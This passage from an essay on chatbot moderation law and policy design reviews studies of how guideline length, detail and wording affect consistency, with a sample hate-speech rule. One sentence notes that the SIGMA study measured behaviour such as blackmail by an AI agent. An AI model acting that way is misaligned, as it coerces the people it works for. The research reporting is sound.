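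The available evidence doesn't show that EU law has had this effect on chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave the EU 91.3% for protecting speech, close behind the US at 93.8% and far above China at 12.0%. In their tests, refusal rates varied widely among models from American companies that work under largely the same laws, and the researchers conclude that companies' design choices play a decisive role. But they ran the tests a year before ChatGPT's designation, so the effects of the EU's strictest duties could still appear.

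The DSA also contains a partial safeguard. Very large services have to consider freedom of expression, among other rights, when they assess risks, so OpenAI will have to examine over-blocking as well as harmful output. An audit might detect a pattern of unjustified refusals, but it would not give a blocked user an answer or restore an account.

The country scores measure protection for speech, so a legal system can score well partly because it imposes few duties on providers. A high score does not help a parent whose child has been harmed by a chatbot. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies accountable. If courts accept that providers have no duty to protect users, and no regulator has power over the product, an injured person may have no remedy even when the provider ignored its own rules.

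In their Verfassungsblog article, Bassini and Palumbo propose a compromise in which providers of generative AI would accept the DSA's duties to manage risks in return for some of the protection from liability that hosts have. This would reduce the pressure to block anything doubtful. But hosts are protected until someone reports the content, and in a private chat the only person who can report it may be the user it is harming. A teenager who trusts a chatbot's advice on suicide is unlikely to report it. The compromise would work better if providers also lost their protection when their own systems had repeatedly flagged the danger.

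Rights to an explanation and an appeal address the opposite error, wrongful blocking, by giving providers a stronger incentive to avoid it. The UK government's planned regulations could give chatbot users a complaints procedure and require providers to consider freedom of expression, but the power to make them covers only duties about illegal content. A novelist who loses an account over a lawful scene that breaks a vague usage policy would still depend on the provider's own appeal process.

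## Whether clearer rules improve moderation

The usual remedy for uneven moderation is to write clearer rules. A provider could make its rules shorter, more detailed or harder to misread, and experiments suggest these changes have quite different effects.

### Shorter guidelines

In *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?*, Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of how well people apply social media platforms' rules. In the first, they randomly assigned laboratory participants to judge whether posts broke the guidelines of ten platforms. The sample was 337 people, according to *Online Talk Series (11)* (2024), a notice from the German research centre ZeMKI for a talk on the early results. The researchers recorded how participants moved through the guidelines, how long they took and how uncertain they felt. Participants often disagreed with one another, especially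 about platforms with longer guidelines.

Nahrgang, Weidmann and colleagues (2025), in *Written for Lawyers or Users?*, measured 89 sets of guidelines and found that the largest platforms tend to have both the longest and the most complex ones. The participants may therefore have struggled with the complexity of the rules rather than their length.

The second study, a preregistered experiment, tested length separately by shortening Meta's guidelines without simplifying the rules. This did not reduce disagreement about what Meta moderates, although early results had suggested that shorter guidelines might improve understanding. Shorter guidelines may still save readers time, but they do not make a complicated rule easier to apply.

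This finding probably applies in part to chatbots, because their users also have to compare a particular text with a general rule. But the participants were not trained moderators with internal guidelines, so their disagreement does not show how consistently a company enforces its rules. Chatbot policies also tend to be too short. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policy, while Anthropic's rules on sexual content are four short lines. A novelist who wants to know whether a love scene is allowed needs more detail than that.

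### More detailed policies

Detail does help language models apply a rule. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, gave a model an advertising policy and asked it whether ads complied. For each subject, they removed the relevant section, cut it to one sentence or left the experts' full text in place. The table shows the F1 scores, where 1 is the best possible result:

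| Subject | No section | One sentence | Full section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Financial claims | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Exploitative content | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Offensive content | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

For two of the four subjects, a one-sentence rule was no better than no section. The full text helped most with financial claims, where the policy depends on exact disclaimers that a model could not predict.

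Longer policies don't always work better, however. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers its policy-reading model, suggests that policies work best at 400–600 tokens, or roughly 300–450 words. It also warns that adding more policies to the same prompt makes the model slightly less accurate. Bluesky's much longer policy still improved decisions in the tests by Majumdar and colleagues. But when the researchers asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, each model cited only about half of the 177 rules.

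### Training a model to follow the text

Clearer wording cannot help a filter that does not follow the policy, such as the one that usually kept its verdict after researchers deleted the relevant rule. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model to avoid this fault. They first had to write policies that produced consistent labels:

1. They drafted a policy with a definition, a list of violations, exceptions and borderline examples.
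2. A language model rewrote the policy in different words, keeping the meaning the same.
3. An automated labelling system applied both versions to the same texts.
4. The researchers reviewed only the texts that received different labels. They corrected the labels and revised the wording that seemed to have caused the difference.
5. They repeated the process until the labels from the two versions matched closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

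The researchers then wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each policy, up to about 25 per subject. A text with a subtle insult might break a broad hate speech policy but not one that bans only violent threats, so the same text had opposite labels under different policies in the training data. A model had to use the policy to score well, because it would get many of these cases wrong if it learned only which texts look hateful.

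The resulting model is about 1% of the size of the largest models, according to the researchers. They compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger model that can read any policy, and ShieldGemma, a filter of similar size with fixed categories:

| Test | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 | ShieldGemma F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, researchers' own data | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Hate speech, outside data | 84% | 84% | 82% |
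| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 52% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on every test, but it had no lead on the outside hate speech data, where even ShieldGemma came close. The researchers' own tests used new texts and new versions of the policies, but both came from the same process that produced the training data. All the tests were in English, GPT-4o is now an old model, and both lead researchers work for Zentropi, the company behind CoPE.

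The study shows that a small model can learn to follow clear policies, but not how much the clarity helped, because the researchers did not train a second model on vague policies for comparison. They also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. That would exclude a ban on election disinformation or an exception for stories with a serious artistic purpose.

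Policy teams can use the rewording method without training a model. If two wordings of a rule that should mean the same thing produce different labels, the texts whose labels changed are a good place to look for ambiguity. As with agreement between judges, matching labels do not prove that the rule is clear.

### Rewording rules to reduce disagreement

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording more directly. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five models judge whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

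For the rewording test, the researchers had one model apply each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation. One way was to read the words narrowly, for example, and another was to look at the rule's purpose. They selected the five rules that produced the most disagreement. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for versions that made the 12 readings agree more often. If *p* is the share of readings that find an answer compliant, the disagreement score is:

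−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. These are the averages over 5,000 conversations, with the rules slightly shortened:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
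| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce these risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

When one of 12 readings dissents, the disagreement score is about 0.41. The original fourth rule therefore produced as much disagreement as if one reading had dissented in every conversation, while the revised version produced as much as if one had dissented in about 8% of conversations.

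Some of this agreement may come from changing what the rule requires. A soup recipe does not oppose torture, so a literal reader could decide that it breaks the original first rule. It clearly complies with the revised rule because it does not promote torture. But the revision also removes the chatbot's duty to discourage cruelty, which would matter if a user boasted about hurting an animal. Seven people checked the revisions for changes in meaning, and most did not think these five revisions changed it substantially.

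Readers can also agree on an absurd result. All 12 readings could find that a soup recipe breaks the revised fourth rule, because the recipe does not literally prioritise actions that reduce global risks. He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule applied more consistently may still not do what its writers intended. Their test also measured how models judge existing answers, not how a chatbot behaves after training on the new wording.

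### One vague rule rewritten

Chakrabarti and colleagues give a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" as an example of a vague rule. One annotator might apply it to any joke about a nationality, while another might apply it only to expressions of hatred. A more precise version for a chatbot might read as follows:

The chatbot must not write text that does any of these things to people because of their race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation:

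- calls for violence against them
- describes them as less than human, or as less intelligent or honest than others
- uses a slur for them

There are two exceptions. The chatbot may quote or describe such a statement if it also criticises the statement or explains its history. It may use a slur that the group has reclaimed if a member of the group is speaking.

Three decided cases show how to apply the rule:

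| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A joke in which people from a named country are too stupid to open a door | Not allowed | It describes them as less intelligent, and humour is not an exception |
| A history lesson about a Nazi poster that compared Jews to rats | Allowed | It describes the comparison and explains its history |
| An essay arguing that a religion is wrong about women's role | Allowed | It criticises a belief, not the people who hold it |

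Suppose a user says she is a lesbian and asks for a Pride march song that includes a slur her friends have reclaimed. The second exception applies only if a member of the group is speaking. The chatbot may therefore write the slur if the speaker is the woman who will sing it, but not if the speaker is the chatbot, which does not belong to the group. The rule does not specify which of them counts as the speaker, or whether the user's word is enough to establish that she is a lesbian.

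The provider could add a fourth decided case that allows songs for the user to perform, but the question would come up again when a straight novelist wanted two gay characters to use the same word with each other.

Models may also apply such an exception badly. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight moderation systems and general models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five people from the relevant community had judged whether the slur's use was reclaimed or hateful. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the community's judgement but made Llama 3 and another model worse. The definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions, and models repeated the new wording whichever label they chose.

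When the researchers gave ShieldGemma an additional statement that reclaimed language was not a violation, its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs but also by 0.06 for hateful ones. The filter's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because it had become more lenient about both.

### What precision costs

The rewritten rule can give poor results even when it is clear. A Scottish user could not get a birthday card joking that Scots are too stupid to come in from the rain. The chatbot could write a story in which every thief belongs to the same ethnic group, because no sentence calls the group dishonest. Users could also get around the ban on slurs by inventing a code word.

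An open standard, such as "do not demean people because of the group they belong to", lets a careful moderator decide all these cases sensibly, but two careful moderators may decide them differently. Suppose a precise rule gives the wrong result for 15 of every 100 difficult requests, while moderators using an open standard each get 10 wrong, independently of one another. The open standard produces fewer errors, but two moderators will disagree on 18% of the requests (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Moderators who all apply the precise rule correctly will never disagree, even when the rule is wrong.

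Whether a precise rule or an open standard is better depends partly on the penalty. An open standard may be acceptable for refusals, since the user can explain the request and try again. Bans need more precise rules because users should be able to foresee what could get them banned.

Listing factors for moderators to consider is a compromise between a vague rule and a rigid one. *Backlash or Bullying?* proposes judging online harassment by its intensity, specificity and persistence, and reports that this gave moderators clear and consistent guidance in a test on discussions from the platform Patio. Anthropic could similarly list what moderators should consider when enforcing its ban on "sustained" cruelty to models, without setting a number of messages that users could stay just below.

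### Consistency without a longer rulebook

He et al. point out that legal systems can use broad standards more safely because courts review how people apply them and follow earlier rulings. AI training lacks comparable safeguards. Providers could copy parts of this system by publishing examples, explaining the purpose of their rules and learning from appeals.

Quint and colleagues recommend clearer guidance built around examples. For models, the choice of examples seems to matter. In the Bluesky tests, past decisions worked about as well as written instructions for the best model, but Wu and colleagues found that six randomly chosen examples were less useful than a one-sentence definition. Using the definition instead of the examples raised average F1 from 0.71 to 0.75 for one small model and from 0.74 to 0.81 for another. OpenAI's guide recommends using both, with four to six short examples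 of content that does and does not break the rule.

Explaining a rule's purpose can also help. In the Bluesky tests, adding the platform's principles to short definitions made models more accurate, particularly Qwen models, although detailed rules helped more. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, had a model write its own training dilemmas from a specification and found that a balanced specification with explanations worked best. Their tests measured behaviour such as blackmail by an AI agent, so they do not show that explanations make content decisions more consistent.

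A provider can also leave a rule unchanged and specify how to interpret it. In a study by He and colleagues, five models received the same instructions for reading a rule, for example to follow its wording or its purpose. Across the five rules tested, disagreement was usually highest when the models received no such instructions. The instructions that worked best varied by rule, so a provider would have to test them on each rule.

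There is less evidence about giving reasons to blocked users. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on social media has given too little attention to differences in who moderates a post, what the violation is and how the explanation is worded. A study of chatbots would also need to test whether explanations help people evade the rules, because the main argument for secrecy is that they do.

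Appeal decisions could settle cases that the wording of a rule leaves open. If a reviewer allowed the Pride song and the provider published an anonymous summary, annotators and later reviewers could treat similar songs the same way. Publishing a bad decision would spread the mistake, so the provider would also need a way to overturn earlier rulings. Tech Policy Press' *A New Policy Framework for Governing Collective Sentiment in Online Communities* (2026) cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that treating moderation as a series of individual decisions produces "accountability theater". That criticism applies to an appeals system that restores one account but leaves the unclear rule in place.

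Researchers have tested examples, explanations of a rule's purpose and instructions for reading it on language models, but mostly by having the models judge content. They do not appear to have tested published appeal decisions in a similar way on generative AI systems. A provider could do this by giving two groups of reviewers the same new disputes, one group with only the rule and the other with earlier decisions as well. It could then compare how often the reviewers in each group agreed with one another, and how often an independent panel thought they were right.
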